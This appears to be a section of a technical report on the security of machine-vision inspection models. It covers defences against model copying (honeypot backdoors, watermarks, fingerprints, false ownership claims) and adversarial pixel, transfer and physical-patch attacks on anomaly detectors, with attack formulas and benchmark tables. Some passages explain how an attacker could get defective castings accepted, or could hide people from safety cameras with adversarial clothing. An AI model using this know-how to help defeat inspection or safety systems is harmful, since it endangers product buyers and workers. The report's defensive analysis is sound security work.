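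These maps would also give a copier more information than any other answer. The version of PatchCore described earlier compares 784 patches per picture with its store, so an unsmoothed map could reveal 784 distances, while a plain score reveals one. Falsifying the map to hinder copying would make the engineers look for the defect in the wrong place.

A plant can ease the conflict by keeping detailed results away from the interface that accepts pictures. The controller that operates the reject gate needs only "pass" or "reject", and engineers can read scores and maps for production pictures on a separate, logged screen that accepts no uploads. If the station keeps maps only for rejected parts, the foundry line stores about 1,700 maps a day instead of 28,800. An intruder who reaches the engineers' screen could still collect 10,000 maps in six days, and the plant would lose the maps of passed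 castings, which would help explain why a defective casting was missed.

### HoneypotNet

HoneypotNet lets the copier build a working substitute but plants a weakness in it. The owner replaces the target's final layer with a "honeypot layer" and repeats three steps:

1. Train a small stand-in copy on the honeypot layer's answers, as a copier would.
2. Search for a patch of pixels that makes the stand-in give one chosen label to almost any picture.
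3. Adjust the honeypot layer so that it answers ordinary pictures as before but gives the chosen label when the patch is present.

The copier submits ordinary pictures and never sees the patch, but the substitute still learns the same weakness from the honeypot layer's answers. To test a suspect model, the owner adds the patch to pictures from other classes and counts how often the model returns the chosen label. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10%.

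They tested five extraction attacks on the four classifiers in the first table. Copies of the protected models gave the chosen label for 52% to 93% of the patched pictures, compared with at most 2% for copies of undefended models. Even copies made with the label-only attack responded to the patch at least 76% of the time. Pruning with up to 1,000 clean pictures did little to remove the weakness.

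HoneypotNet gives evidence of copying but does very little to prevent it. In one CIFAR-10 attack, the copy of the protected model had 82.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the copy of the undefended model. The owner could threaten to publish the patch, since publishing it would make the copy unreliable for anyone who uses it.

On an inspection line, the choice of label matters because the owner's model also responds to the patch. If the label is "pass", someone who discovers the patch may be able to get bad castings accepted. If it is "reject", the test proves little, because an unrelated anomaly detector would also reject a casting with a strange patch on it. If the model names defects, the owner could choose a rare defect class, so that the station still rejects the part but an unrelated model would be unlikely to give the same name.

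### Watermarks, fingerprints and dataset inference

A watermark is a response that the owner trains a model to give to a set of secret inputs. For example, the owner might train the foundry's model to label 100 specially marked pictures "porosity", although they show none. HoneypotNet's patch works in much the same way, except that the owner can add it to any picture.

A fingerprint uses behaviour that the model already has, so the owner doesn't have to change the model or lose accuracy. The owner alters pictures until they lie close to the target's decision boundary, where small differences between models matter most. A copy should often give the same answers as the target on these pictures, while an independently trained model should have a slightly different boundary.

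Dataset inference checks a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. A model usually places the pictures it was trained on farther from its decision boundary than new ones. The owner trains a second, small model to recognise this difference, then uses it to test whether the suspect model places the owner's private pictures as it would its own training pictures. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that the method can also wrongly identify an independent model as stolen if its training pictures come from the same distribution as the owner's. Two foundries that photograph the same casting under similar lamps could easily be in that position.

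A stolen PatchCore file may be easier to recognise. If the owner submits one of the pictures used to build the store, any patch that the store still contains should have a distance of zero. A rival's store, built from other castings, should almost never give an exact match. This idea is untested. The test requires a defect map and the same image processing, and a thief could defeat it by adding a little noise to the stored vectors.

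All these methods require submitting pictures to the suspect model, which an owner can do if the thief sells cameras or runs a cloud service. But Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens point out in *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications* that such marks don't help when a thief uses the model only internally, as a rival foundry probably would.

### How much agreement is enough

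Suppose the owner has 40 secret pictures and the suspect model gives the expected answer on 34 of them. If an innocent model gives the expected answer to each picture with probability p, independently, the chance of at least m matches in n pictures is:

P = Σ (from k = m to n) C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. With p = 0.5, the chance of 34 or more matches is about 1 in 240,000, which looks like strong evidence.

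If an innocent model matches each secret picture with probability p = 0.7, it has a 2.4% chance of matching on 34 or more of the 40. An innocent model might well have a p that high, because it has learned to inspect the same castings. If the owner tests 50 such models, there is a 70% chance that at least one matches on 34 or more. The owner should therefore measure p on models trained independently to inspect the same product, and fix the threshold before testing any rival. The secret pictures should also differ from one another, since 40 near-identical pictures may provide little more evidence than one.

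*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold with the same formula. The method alters a set of pictures until the model's responses form a registered pattern of 256 black and white squares, such as a small logo. A suspect model is accepted as a copy if at most 80 squares are wrong. An innocent model would match the pattern that closely less than once in a billion tries, provided each of its squares is as random as a coin flip.

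### Which marks survive

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, tested four existing watermarks and one of their own on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They made copies with 25,000 queries, using two extraction attacks. They also tried to remove the watermarks with a new method. It makes large adversarial changes to some of the thief's pictures, labels them at random, and retrains the model on them and ordinary ones. The thief needs only 5% of the labelled pictures in the task's dataset.

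The unmarked classifier had 93.6% accuracy. The last two columns show how often a model still gave the planted response.

| Watermark | Accuracy after marking | In copies made by queries | In the original after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 92.0% | 99% or more | Under 10% |
| MEA-Defender | 85.9% | 99% | 8% |
| Blend | 93.6% | 39–43% | 10% |
| MBW | 73.8% | 10% | 4% |
| Class-feature | 93.3% | 88–94% | 97% |

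The EWE watermark survived extraction almost perfectly and also survived ordinary pruning, but the new removal method erased it while reducing accuracy by about half a point. Older watermarking methods add a small mark to a normal picture and give the marked copy a different label, so the model's decision boundary has to run between the two versions. The removal method destroys the watermark by shifting that boundary.

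The class-feature watermark avoids such pairs by giving one label to pictures of several unrelated subjects. A model that was not copied from the watermarked one should give these pictures many different labels. Xiao, Ye and colleagues count a response as a match if it has either the planted label or a second label that the pictures cluster around after a removal attack. By that count, CIFAR-10 classifiers without the watermark matched 12% of the time.

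When the thief copied the model through queries and then attacked the watermark, CIFAR-10 copies still matched 75% to 79% of the time. The abstract gives a minimum of 70.15% across all tasks, but one copy of a classifier for CIFAR-20, another set of small photographs, matched only 64.67% of the time. That is still far above the 7% for unmarked models on the same task.

This watermark would suit a model that sorts defects into many classes, but not a pass-or-reject anomaly detector, which should reject every unrelated picture anyway. The removal tests did not include HoneypotNet, but it might have the same weakness as the older watermarks, since its patch also separates two versions of the same picture.

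Shao, Zhu and colleagues compared fingerprinting methods on classifiers of flowers and dog breeds. The first three columns show how many reused models each method recognised, and the last shows how many models it wrongly identified as reused.

| Fingerprint | Fine-tuned (12) | Pruned (12) | Copied by queries (8) | Innocent (144 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 100% | 100% | 50% | 30.6% |
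| MetaV | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 4.8% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 100% | 50% | 4.0% |
| Zest | 100% | 92% | 25% | 7.6% |
| SAC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39.6% |
| FIT-Print | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Most methods detected a stolen model file that had been modified, but several had trouble detecting substitutes trained on the original model's answers. SAC detected every substitute, but it also wrongly flagged 57 of the 144 comparisons in which no model had been stolen.

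FIT-Print made no mistakes, but its test was fairly easy. The 144 comparisons used only 48 models, and two thirds of them compared a flower classifier with a dog classifier. A model that inspects the same castings but was not stolen would be a harder case. The main version of FIT-Print also needs the suspect model's scores, which a thief can withhold.

### False claims of ownership

Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed how a dishonest owner can use these methods to accuse an innocent competitor. The accuser trains a model and alters pictures until several independently trained models make the same mistake on them, then registers these pictures as the "secret" test set. If a competitor later trains its own model without copying, that model tends to make the same mistakes, and the test appears to prove theft.

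False claims of theft succeeded against all six published methods tested, including EWE and dataset inference, when the threshold was halfway between the results of independent models and those of real copies. With the strictest threshold, they failed only against one watermark, on two of the three datasets. One innocent target, Amazon's Rekognition service for analysing faces, gave the accuser's expected answer on about 68% of 100 pictures. The strictest threshold was at most 59% for the methods that count matching answers.

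As a partial safeguard, the owner can register a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and the secret pictures with a trusted party, which records the date. This stops an accuser from designing the pictures after querying a competitor's model. It doesn't stop the attack on Rekognition, because Liu, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the accuser had registered the pictures before the competitor's model existed.

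To address that problem, a court or its expert trains several independent control models, without access to the owner's model, and runs the secret pictures on them. If the test identifies these models as copies too, the claim fails. For an inspection model, the expert would need many pictures of the same casting, which might have to come from the two parties in the dispute. The scarcity of such pictures also limits false accusers, since Liu, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the accuser had data like the competitor's.

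The expert could also create the secret pictures, so that the accuser doesn't choose them. The expert can create pictures for a fingerprint once there is a dispute, as long as the owner has registered the model itself. But the expert has to choose the pictures for a watermark before the owner trains or marks the model, so every owner pays for a service that few will use.

FIT-Print makes false claims harder by requiring a model's outputs to match a specific pattern, such as a logo. Finding pictures that make many independent models share some mistake is fairly easy, but finding ones that make them all produce the same logo is much harder. When Shao, Zhu and colleagues tried to create such pictures by optimising them on independent models, the error rate on other independent models hardly changed.

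### A different mark for each customer

A machine builder that finds its model in a competitor's camera also wants to know which customer leaked it. Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens give each customer a model with a different 30-bit code, out of about a billion possible codes. They create 30 secret pictures that lie on the boundary between two classes, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each customer, they retrain the model slightly so that it assigns each picture to the class that matches one bit of the customer's code. The builder can then read the code of any suspect model by running it on the same 30 pictures.

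Marking a CIFAR-10 model took 8 seconds and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points, while marking an ImageNet model took 47 seconds and lowered its accuracy by 2 points. An inspection machine builder would have to check how much of such a loss comes from additional missed defects.

They then modified the marked models as a thief might. Further training changed at most 3 of the 30 bits. Resetting the last layer and retraining changed up to 10 bits on ImageNet, and training on adversarial examples changed about 6 on two of the three datasets. They didn't test whether the code survives when someone trains a substitute model on the answers a customer receives, so the results apply only to leaked model files.

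The number of changed bits determines whether the code still identifies anyone. Suppose a builder has given random codes to 200 customers besides the one who leaked the model:

| Bits changed in the leaked model | Innocent customers whose code fits at least as well |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 on average |
| 6 | 0.14 on average |
| 10 | About 10 on average |

With 3 changed bits, the builder can be fairly sure which customer's model leaked. With 6, there is about a 13% chance that at least one other customer's code fits as well as the right one, and with 10 the code is nearly useless. Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens suggest adding redundancy to the codes. A builder with only a few hundred customers could also choose codes that differ from one another in many positions, so that they could still be told apart after more bits had changed. Even a perfect match shows whose copy leaked but not who leaked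 it, since an intruder or a repair shop could have taken the file from that customer's camera.

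## Small pixel changes that defeat inspection models

Someone who has copied an inspection model can use the copy to work out which pixels to change so that a picture of a cracked casting passes. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. In published tests, such changes lowered the scores of leading anomaly detectors from near perfect to far below chance. But the tests favour the attacker in several ways, and nobody can tell from the reported figures how many bad parts would get through.

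### How tiny changes add up

A hypothetical inspection model takes a greyscale picture of a casting, 224 by 224 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255, by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and rejects the casting if the total is above a threshold.

Suppose a crack changes 1,000 pixels by 100 brightness steps each, always in the direction that raises the score. The crack is easy to see and adds 100,000 to the score. An attacker can cancel this by changing every pixel in the image by two steps, darkening those with a weight of +1 and brightening those with a weight of −1. The image has 50,176 pixels, so the score falls by 100,352. The cracked casting now scores slightly lower than it would have without the crack.

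Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 448 (2 × √50,176), because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out.

For any linear model with weights wᵢ, if no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in the score is:

ε × Σ |wᵢ|

This sum grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays just as hard to see. Real networks aren't linear, but those built from ReLUs are linear in pieces, so for small changes they often behave much like this example.

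### One step or many

In a real network, the attacker finds the right direction for each pixel from the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast the output changes as each pixel gets brighter. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute it with ordinary training software. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses it once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

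Here x is the image, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so every pixel changes by the full perturbation budget ε. For the linear model above, this is the best possible attack within that budget.

In a real network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

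xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and P moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. If a pixel started at 120 and the budget is 8 intensity levels, P keeps it between 112 and 128.

An anomaly detector gives a score S instead of a class, so the attack works on the score directly:

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + d · α · sign(∇ₓ S(xₜ)) )

The attacker sets d to +1 for a good part, which raises its score, and to −1 for a defective one, which lowers it. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) tested this attack on five detectors, changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps. On MVTec AD's toothbrush images, the attack reduced the detectors' AUROCs from 85–100% to 0, meaning that every defective toothbrush scored lower than every good one.

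### PatchCore under attack

In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, with 1,000 PGD steps and pixel changes of up to 8/255. PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 99.1% to 3.9%. Six other detectors without special protection scored between 0% and 13.7%.

PatchGuard is also the name of their own detector, which they trained to resist such attacks:

| Test pictures | PatchCore, clean | PatchCore, attacked | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, attacked |
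|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD (15 products and materials) | 99.1% | 3.9% | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| VisA (circuit boards, food and other objects) | 95.1% | 1.7% | 88.5% | 74.3% |
| BTAD (three industrial products) | 96.9% | 2.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| MPDD (metal parts) | 91.3% | 6.8% | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| WFDD (woven fabric) | 96.3% | 3.9% | 84.2% | 65.0% |

PatchCore's weak point is its feature network. If small pixel changes move a cracked patch's feature vector close to a stored vector, PatchCore classifies the patch as normal, even if its store of patches is perfectly accurate.

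### Training on artificial defects

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

min over θ of [ average over pictures of ( max over δ of L(x + δ; θ) ) ]

The inner part searches for the most harmful change δ within the budget, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the resulting error.

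Anomaly detectors are difficult to defend against small pixel changes because they train mainly on good parts. A model that has never seen a defective part can't learn to recognise one in an image that an attacker has altered. When Nafez and colleagues gave PatchCore an adversarially trained feature network, its AUROC under attack rose only to 14.3%, and its AUROC on unaltered images fell to 92.3%.

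PatchGuard gets around this by making artificial defects:

1. It finds the product in a picture of a good part, using a ready-made network to show which regions matter.
2. It marks a tilted rectangle on the product, between 5% and 30% of the picture's width and height.
3. It distorts the inside of the rectangle and leaves the rest alone, so the exact position of the "defect" is known.
4. It attacks both the good picture and the damaged one with ten PGD steps.
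5. It learns to label each small patch as normal or damaged, in the attacked pictures as well as the unaltered ones.

The model is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch draw on information from the others. Nafez and colleagues added a loss term that makes each patch draw on more of the others, reasoning that an attacker would then have to disturb more of the picture. On MVTec AD, this raised the AUROC under attack from 60.7% to 71.1% and lowered the AUROC without an attack by 1.2 points.

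With ordinary training, PatchGuard's model had an AUROC of 94.7% on clean images and 12.9% under attack. Adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack by 58 points but lowered the clean AUROC by 6.6 points, which left PatchGuard 11 points behind an ordinary PatchCore on clean images. The loss was uneven, and on screws PatchGuard's clean AUROC was 55.4%, barely better than guessing.

### Two defences for smaller changes

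*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* presents AdvRAD, a detector built on a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. Researchers had already used diffusion models to clean altered pictures before passing them to a classifier. In inspection, however, a diffusion model trained on good parts removes the defect along with the attacker's changes.

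Cao and colleagues measured this by placing such a cleaner in front of an existing detector, and no setting they tried did well on both attacked and unattacked images. With light cleaning, the detector's AUROC on MVTec AD was 93.2% on unattacked images but only 22.7% on attacked ones. Making the cleaning twenty times as strong raised the AUROC on attacked images to 53.2% but lowered it to 78.7% on unattacked ones.

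AdvRAD adds noise to a picture, uses a network to remove the noise in one step, and compares the result with the original. The network redraws a cracked part as a good one even if someone has altered the picture, so the difference stays large. The vial inspection described earlier also scores the difference between a picture and its redrawn version.

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training instead. Its detector, COBRA, distorts pictures of good parts to make artificial anomalies and discards distortions too mild to count as anomalies. It then learns features that are similar for a picture and its attacked version, but very different for the picture and its distorted version.

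The table compares results on MVTec AD at a budget of 2 of 255. PatchGuard appears in a version trained for that budget.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1% | 7.2% |
| AdvRAD | 93.9% | 81.1% |
| PatchGuard | 90.1% | 80.3% |
| COBRA | 89.1% | 75.1% |

AdvRAD is the oldest of the three defences and has the best results here, although the studies didn't use identical attacks. It relies partly on random noise, so Cao and colleagues also tried an attack that averages the gradient over many noise samples. On VisA, this lowered AdvRAD's AUROC under attack from 81.3% to 73.9%. COBRA can perform much worse on ordinary pictures, with a clean AUROC of 75.2% on VisA, compared with 95.1% for PatchCore.

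Cao and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a version of AdvRAD that averages its scores over many noisy copies of a picture. If a share p of the noisy copies scores above the threshold, the average stays above the threshold for any alteration smaller than:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.125 and p = 0.9, R is 0.16. For pictures of bottles, the guaranteed AUROC at that noise level was 92% for alterations up to 0.1 and zero at 0.2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every colour value in a 256 by 256 picture by 2/255 is an alteration of about 3.5. The guarantee therefore covers only changes far smaller than those in the attacks above.

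### Detectors with a handful of reference pictures

Some newer detectors need only one to eight pictures of good parts because they use a very general feature network. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) describes an attack on one that works much like PatchCore. The detector uses DINOv2, a public network from Meta, and compares each of a picture's 1,024 patches with those in the reference pictures.

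Detectors of this kind are awkward to attack with gradients because the score depends on which stored patch is nearest. This can switch with every small change to the image, making the gradient jump. Khan and Krawczyk avoided this by training a small stand-in network, on 50 further pictures of good parts, to predict each patch's distance to its nearest stored neighbour. The stand-in's predictions ranked patches in nearly the same order as the true distances, and its gradient was smooth enough for 20 steps of PGD.

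They also designed a defence with two parts. The first scores eight slightly shifted versions of the picture and takes the median score for each patch. DINOv2 divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the attacker tunes the changes to that grid, so a shift of a few pixels weakens them. The second is a small network trained on the reference pictures to turn altered features back into clean ones.

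| Reference pictures | Clean | Attacked | Clean, with defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 20.8% | 96.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 23.9% | 96.8% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 25.8% | 97.7% | 76.2% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 23.5% | 98.2% | 82.6% |

These figures are AUROCs on MVTec AD at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The defence reduces performance on ordinary MVTec AD images by almost nothing, and on ordinary VisA and MPDD images by at most two or three points with four reference images. For a plant, this small loss is a big advantage over adversarial training.

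The last column is too optimistic, however, because that attack didn't account for the defence, which a real attacker who had copied the software would know about. When Khan and Krawczyk attacked the whole system, including the random shifts, the figure for four reference pictures fell from 76.2% to 67.1%. On the metal parts in MPDD, it fell to 55.4%, close to chance.

### Signs that a stronger attack would do more

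An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so a well-designed attack should never improve a detector's AUROC. In some published results, however, the AUROC rises under attack. PatchGuard's rose from 71.8% on ordinary capsule pictures to 79.6% on attacked ones, and COBRA's rose from 60.7% to 84.9% on carpet. A better attack would lower both attacked figures.

For PatchGuard, the likely cause is that the test's attack on defective pictures makes the damaged patches look normal but also makes the normal patches look damaged. PatchGuard averages its five highest patch scores, so the second change pushes the picture back towards rejection. Someone trying to get a bad part accepted would leave the normal patches alone. Nafez and colleagues write that PatchGuard withstands this simpler attack, but they give no figures.

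Khan and Krawczyk designed their attack the same way, so it too may underestimate how easily an attacker could cause escapes. They also re-tested PatchGuard with 20 attack steps instead of 1,000 and got an AUROC of 92.7% on clean images and 68.3% under attack, compared with 88.1% and 71.1% in the original study. The weaker attack should have done less damage, but the AUROC under attack was lower, so differences of a few points between studies probably don't mean much.

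### From AUROC to escapes

These tests alter images of both good and defective parts, which is why an AUROC can fall far below the 50% that guessing would give. A supplier with bad castings wants to alter only the images of the bad ones, and the plant's threshold stays where the engineers set it, so the published AUROC doesn't determine the escape rate.

AUROC alone does not determine the escape rate, the share of bad castings that pass inspection. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the scores of good and bad castings follow bell curves of the same width, and that engineers set the threshold to reject 5% of the good ones. An AUROC of 99.1% on clean images then means an escape rate of about 4%. An attack could lower the AUROC to 3.9% entirely by raising the scores of good castings, which would leave the escape rate at about 4%, or entirely by lowering the scores of bad castings, which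 would let nearly all of them pass.

If the attack moves both groups equally, the results for the two detectors are:

| | PatchCore | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes, no attack | 4% | 49% |
| Escapes, bad castings altered | 89% | 66% |
| False rejects, no attack | 5% | 5% |
| False rejects, good castings altered | 90% | 11% |

The most important figure here may be the 49% of defects that PatchGuard would miss at this threshold on an ordinary day, despite its clean AUROC of 88.1%. Of the foundry line's roughly 288 bad castings a day, PatchGuard would pass about 141, while PatchCore would pass about 13. PatchGuard would let fewer through only if an attacker altered more than about two thirds of the bad castings. It does look better against someone who wants to stop the line by getting good castings rejected.

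This calculation is rough, because real scores don't follow exact bell curves and the figures are averages over 15 products. But it suggests that few plants should accept an 11-point loss in clean AUROC to guard against an attack that nobody has documented in a factory. A defence that preserves accuracy on unaltered images, like Khan and Krawczyk's, is easier to justify even if it resists attacks less well.

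The tests also assume a powerful attacker who has the detector's parameters, controls every pixel, and knows which parts are defective. Khan and Krawczyk's attack even uses a map of the defect. An attacker can easily do without knowing which parts are defective by lowering the score of every picture. Controlling every pixel requires access to the image stream, which the next section covers.

Time may also limit these attacks. PatchCore took 0.17 seconds per image in the original paper's tests. If each attack step takes three times as long, 20 steps take about ten seconds and 1,000 steps take eight and a half minutes. The foundry photographs a casting every three seconds, so an intruder who alters live pictures would need faster hardware, fewer steps, or pictures prepared in advance.

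### Circuit boards, metal parts and steel

Averages hide large differences between products. The table gives AUROCs for some of the parts most like those inspected in factories. The PatchGuard figures are for a budget of 8 of 255 and the AdvRAD figures for 2 of 255, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Part | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, attacked | AdvRAD, clean | AdvRAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
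| Circuit board 1 | 95.4% | 85.3% | 95.9% | 87.6% |
| Circuit board 2 | 97.3% | 91.2% | 99.4% | 94.6% |
| Circuit board 3 | 94.8% | 73.5% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Circuit board 4 | 98.5% | 92.1% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| Metal nut | 88.8% | 54.4% | 91.0% | 85.9% |
| Cable | 87.3% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 38.9% |
| Metal plate | 100% | 86.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Metal tubes | 70.4% | 42.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

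Both defences did well on circuit boards. Cao and colleagues tested four unprotected detectors on the same boards, and all four fell to 2.4% or less. On metal parts, the results vary so much that a foundry couldn't use them to predict its own. Results for Khan and Krawczyk's defence vary just as widely. With one reference picture, its AUROC under attack was 99.7% on leather and 27% on screws.

All of these are anomaly detectors. Attack tests on steel-defect classifiers are hard to find, although researchers have tested such classifiers on poor-quality images. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained four classifiers to distinguish six kinds of steel surface defect. The best classified 99.3% of the test images correctly, but this fell to 87.8% after mild artificial degradation and to less than 40% after stronger degradation.

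Nobody chose that degradation to fool the model, so the result shows how fragile the classifier is but not how it would perform under attack. The linear example suggests that a classifier that handles blur and noise well could still fail against PGD, since random changes moved the score by 448 and chosen changes moved it by 100,352. The dataset also has no images of sound steel, so a wrong answer means the classifier mistook one type of defect for another, not that it passed defective steel as sound.

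Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya send a picture to a person whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.90 or its two best guesses are within 0.10 of each other. Under this rule, the system classified only 33 test pictures (12%) without a person, and got them all right. The rule would catch an attack that only just changes the answer. It gives less protection against an attacker who knows the thresholds, because PGD can keep altering the picture until the classifier gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

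### Pictures designed on a copy

An attacker without the target model's parameters can design the altered picture on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target, which researchers call transfer. In the method as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes it, the attacker does not query the target while designing the picture, so the query record contains no sign of the attack until the altered picture arrives.

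Pixel changes that fool one model can transfer to another because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar things. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two linear models trained on different pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s. They learned similar weights, so the same changes would tend to fool both.

The substitute doesn't have to be very similar to the target. In the linear example, suppose the attacker's copy has the right sign for only 65% of the weights. Changing each pixel by eight steps then helps the attacker at 65% of the pixels and hurts at 35%, so the target's total falls by about 120,000 (8 × 50,176 × 0.30), which is still more than the crack added. With 60% of the signs right, the total falls by only about 80,000, and the casting fails inspection.

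According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), between a few percent and almost 100% of altered pictures that fool one model also fool another, depending on the two models and the data. An attacker can make this more likely by designing a picture that fools several substitute models at once.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) ran a much larger test, covering 3,540 pairings of 60 models that recognise faked images. Attacks transferred more successfully when the two models shared a base network or training data. Targets that mostly resisted attacks built on one substitute model were often vulnerable to attacks built on another. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that detectors that identify AI-generated images by redrawing them were also highly vulnerable, even when the attacker didn't know the target's training data or method.

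Nobody seems to have measured a transfer rate on inspection models. Many of them share a public base network, which should help the attacker. A copy's fidelity is a poor guide to how useful it would be for the attack. The copy described earlier that passes every casting has 94% fidelity on ordinary production pictures, but its output never changes, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow.

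The closest evidence comes from Khan and Krawczyk, who designed adversarial images on a stand-in model and fooled the real detector with them. But the stand-in used the target's own feature network and learned from true distances to the target's stored patches, so it was built with far more information about the target than an ordinary substitute. The simulated side-channel copies described earlier were also unusually close to their target, and their adversarial examples worked about as well as ones designed with the true weights.

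An outsider might still be able to build such a stand-in. DINOv2 is public, and an unsmoothed defect map shows the distances the stand-in has to learn. Fifty pictures with 1,024 patches each would give about 51,000 examples. On the foundry line, an intruder who could read the pictures and the maps would collect that many in two and a half minutes. Nobody has tested whether this works, and a detector with a larger store of patches might take more examples to imitate.

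## Attacks through the scene, the lens and the camera connection

An attacker has to break into the camera system to change pixels directly, but can change the object in front of the camera without hacking, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out. An attacker can also mark the lens, disturb the sensor, or swap frames on the network.

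Nobody seems to have published a physical trial of these attacks on a working production line. The closest work, *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023), measured how crafted images affected an inspection classifier, with two manufacturers, Philips Consumer Lifestyle and Iber-Oleff, as partners. In its scenario, an intruder tampers with the camera's data, not with the product or the light. Most of the evidence below comes from tests on people, vehicles and household objects.

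### What printing and photographing do to a pattern

Printing an image and photographing it usually destroys faint pixel changes. In the linear example from the previous section, the attack works because every pixel changes in the right direction. If the pattern shifts one pixel to the side and neighbouring weights are unrelated, only about half the changes are still in the right direction, and the attack has no more effect than random noise.

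Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, explain that an attacker's pattern degrades in two steps that digital attacks skip. Printing it loses some colour and detail, and then the angle, distance, light, blur and sensor quality change how it appears in the camera image. Physical attacks therefore mostly use visible patches with bold shapes.

To make a patch robust, attackers optimise it over many simulated views at once:

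minimise over δ: average over x and t of L( f( A(x, δ, t) ) )

Here A pastes the patch δ into picture x after a random change t, such as a rotation or a different brightness. The detector is f, and L measures how confidently f still finds the object. Many methods also penalise colours that printers can't produce and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much effectiveness a patch can lose when it is printed. Two detectors recognised five objects with an average confidence of 0.97. Patches pasted in digitally lowered this to 0.66, but the same patches printed on a $35,000 machine lowered it only to 0.90. Even in a laboratory where nothing moved, 78% of pixels changed on average between photographs taken 30 seconds apart. The patches used default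 settings and were only moderately effective before printing, so the result doesn't show that printed patches are generally ineffective.

In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), printed camouflage on a 1:18 miniature car succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of model attacked. Success rates were higher in simulation, and the paper attributes the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

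An inspection station makes the attacker's task easier because its geometry is fixed. A pattern meant for a casting needs to work only at one distance, under one lamp and from one or a few angles. An attacker with the same camera and lamp could test it under nearly identical conditions. But plant operators also know what the image should look like, so foreign material and changes in the background are easier to notice than on a street.

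### Patches on parts, robots and people

A parts supplier can put a pattern on a casting without access to the plant. Most adversarial patches in the research hide a whole object from an object detector, which is a different problem from hiding a crack. An anomaly detector would probably flag a sticker placed over the crack. A sticker beside the crack would have to make the detector score both the crack and the sticker as normal. With PatchCore, a sticker some distance away would probably have little effect on the score of the image patch containing the crack.

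Object detectors trained on named defects may be more exposed, since they can ignore a sticker that resembles none of those defects. A supplier might still do better to fill the crack with metal paste and grind it flat, which requires no knowledge of the model. Getting a good casting rejected is even easier, because a smear of grease might be enough.

Patches could also interfere with a robot. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), two printed patches disrupted a real robot's handling tasks. The attacker places a patch with the object whose handling they want to disrupt, and can target another object by moving the same patch. The attacker needs access to the robot's work area or to something that will enter it.

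For cameras that watch safety zones, the relevant attack is clothing that hides a person from the detector. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) designed shirts, trousers and hats to evade detection throughout a video of someone walking. They simulated cloth movement and changes in light and viewing angle. Workers have little reason to hide from a robot's safety system, but a saboteur could supply them with such clothes.

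### Which patch defences held

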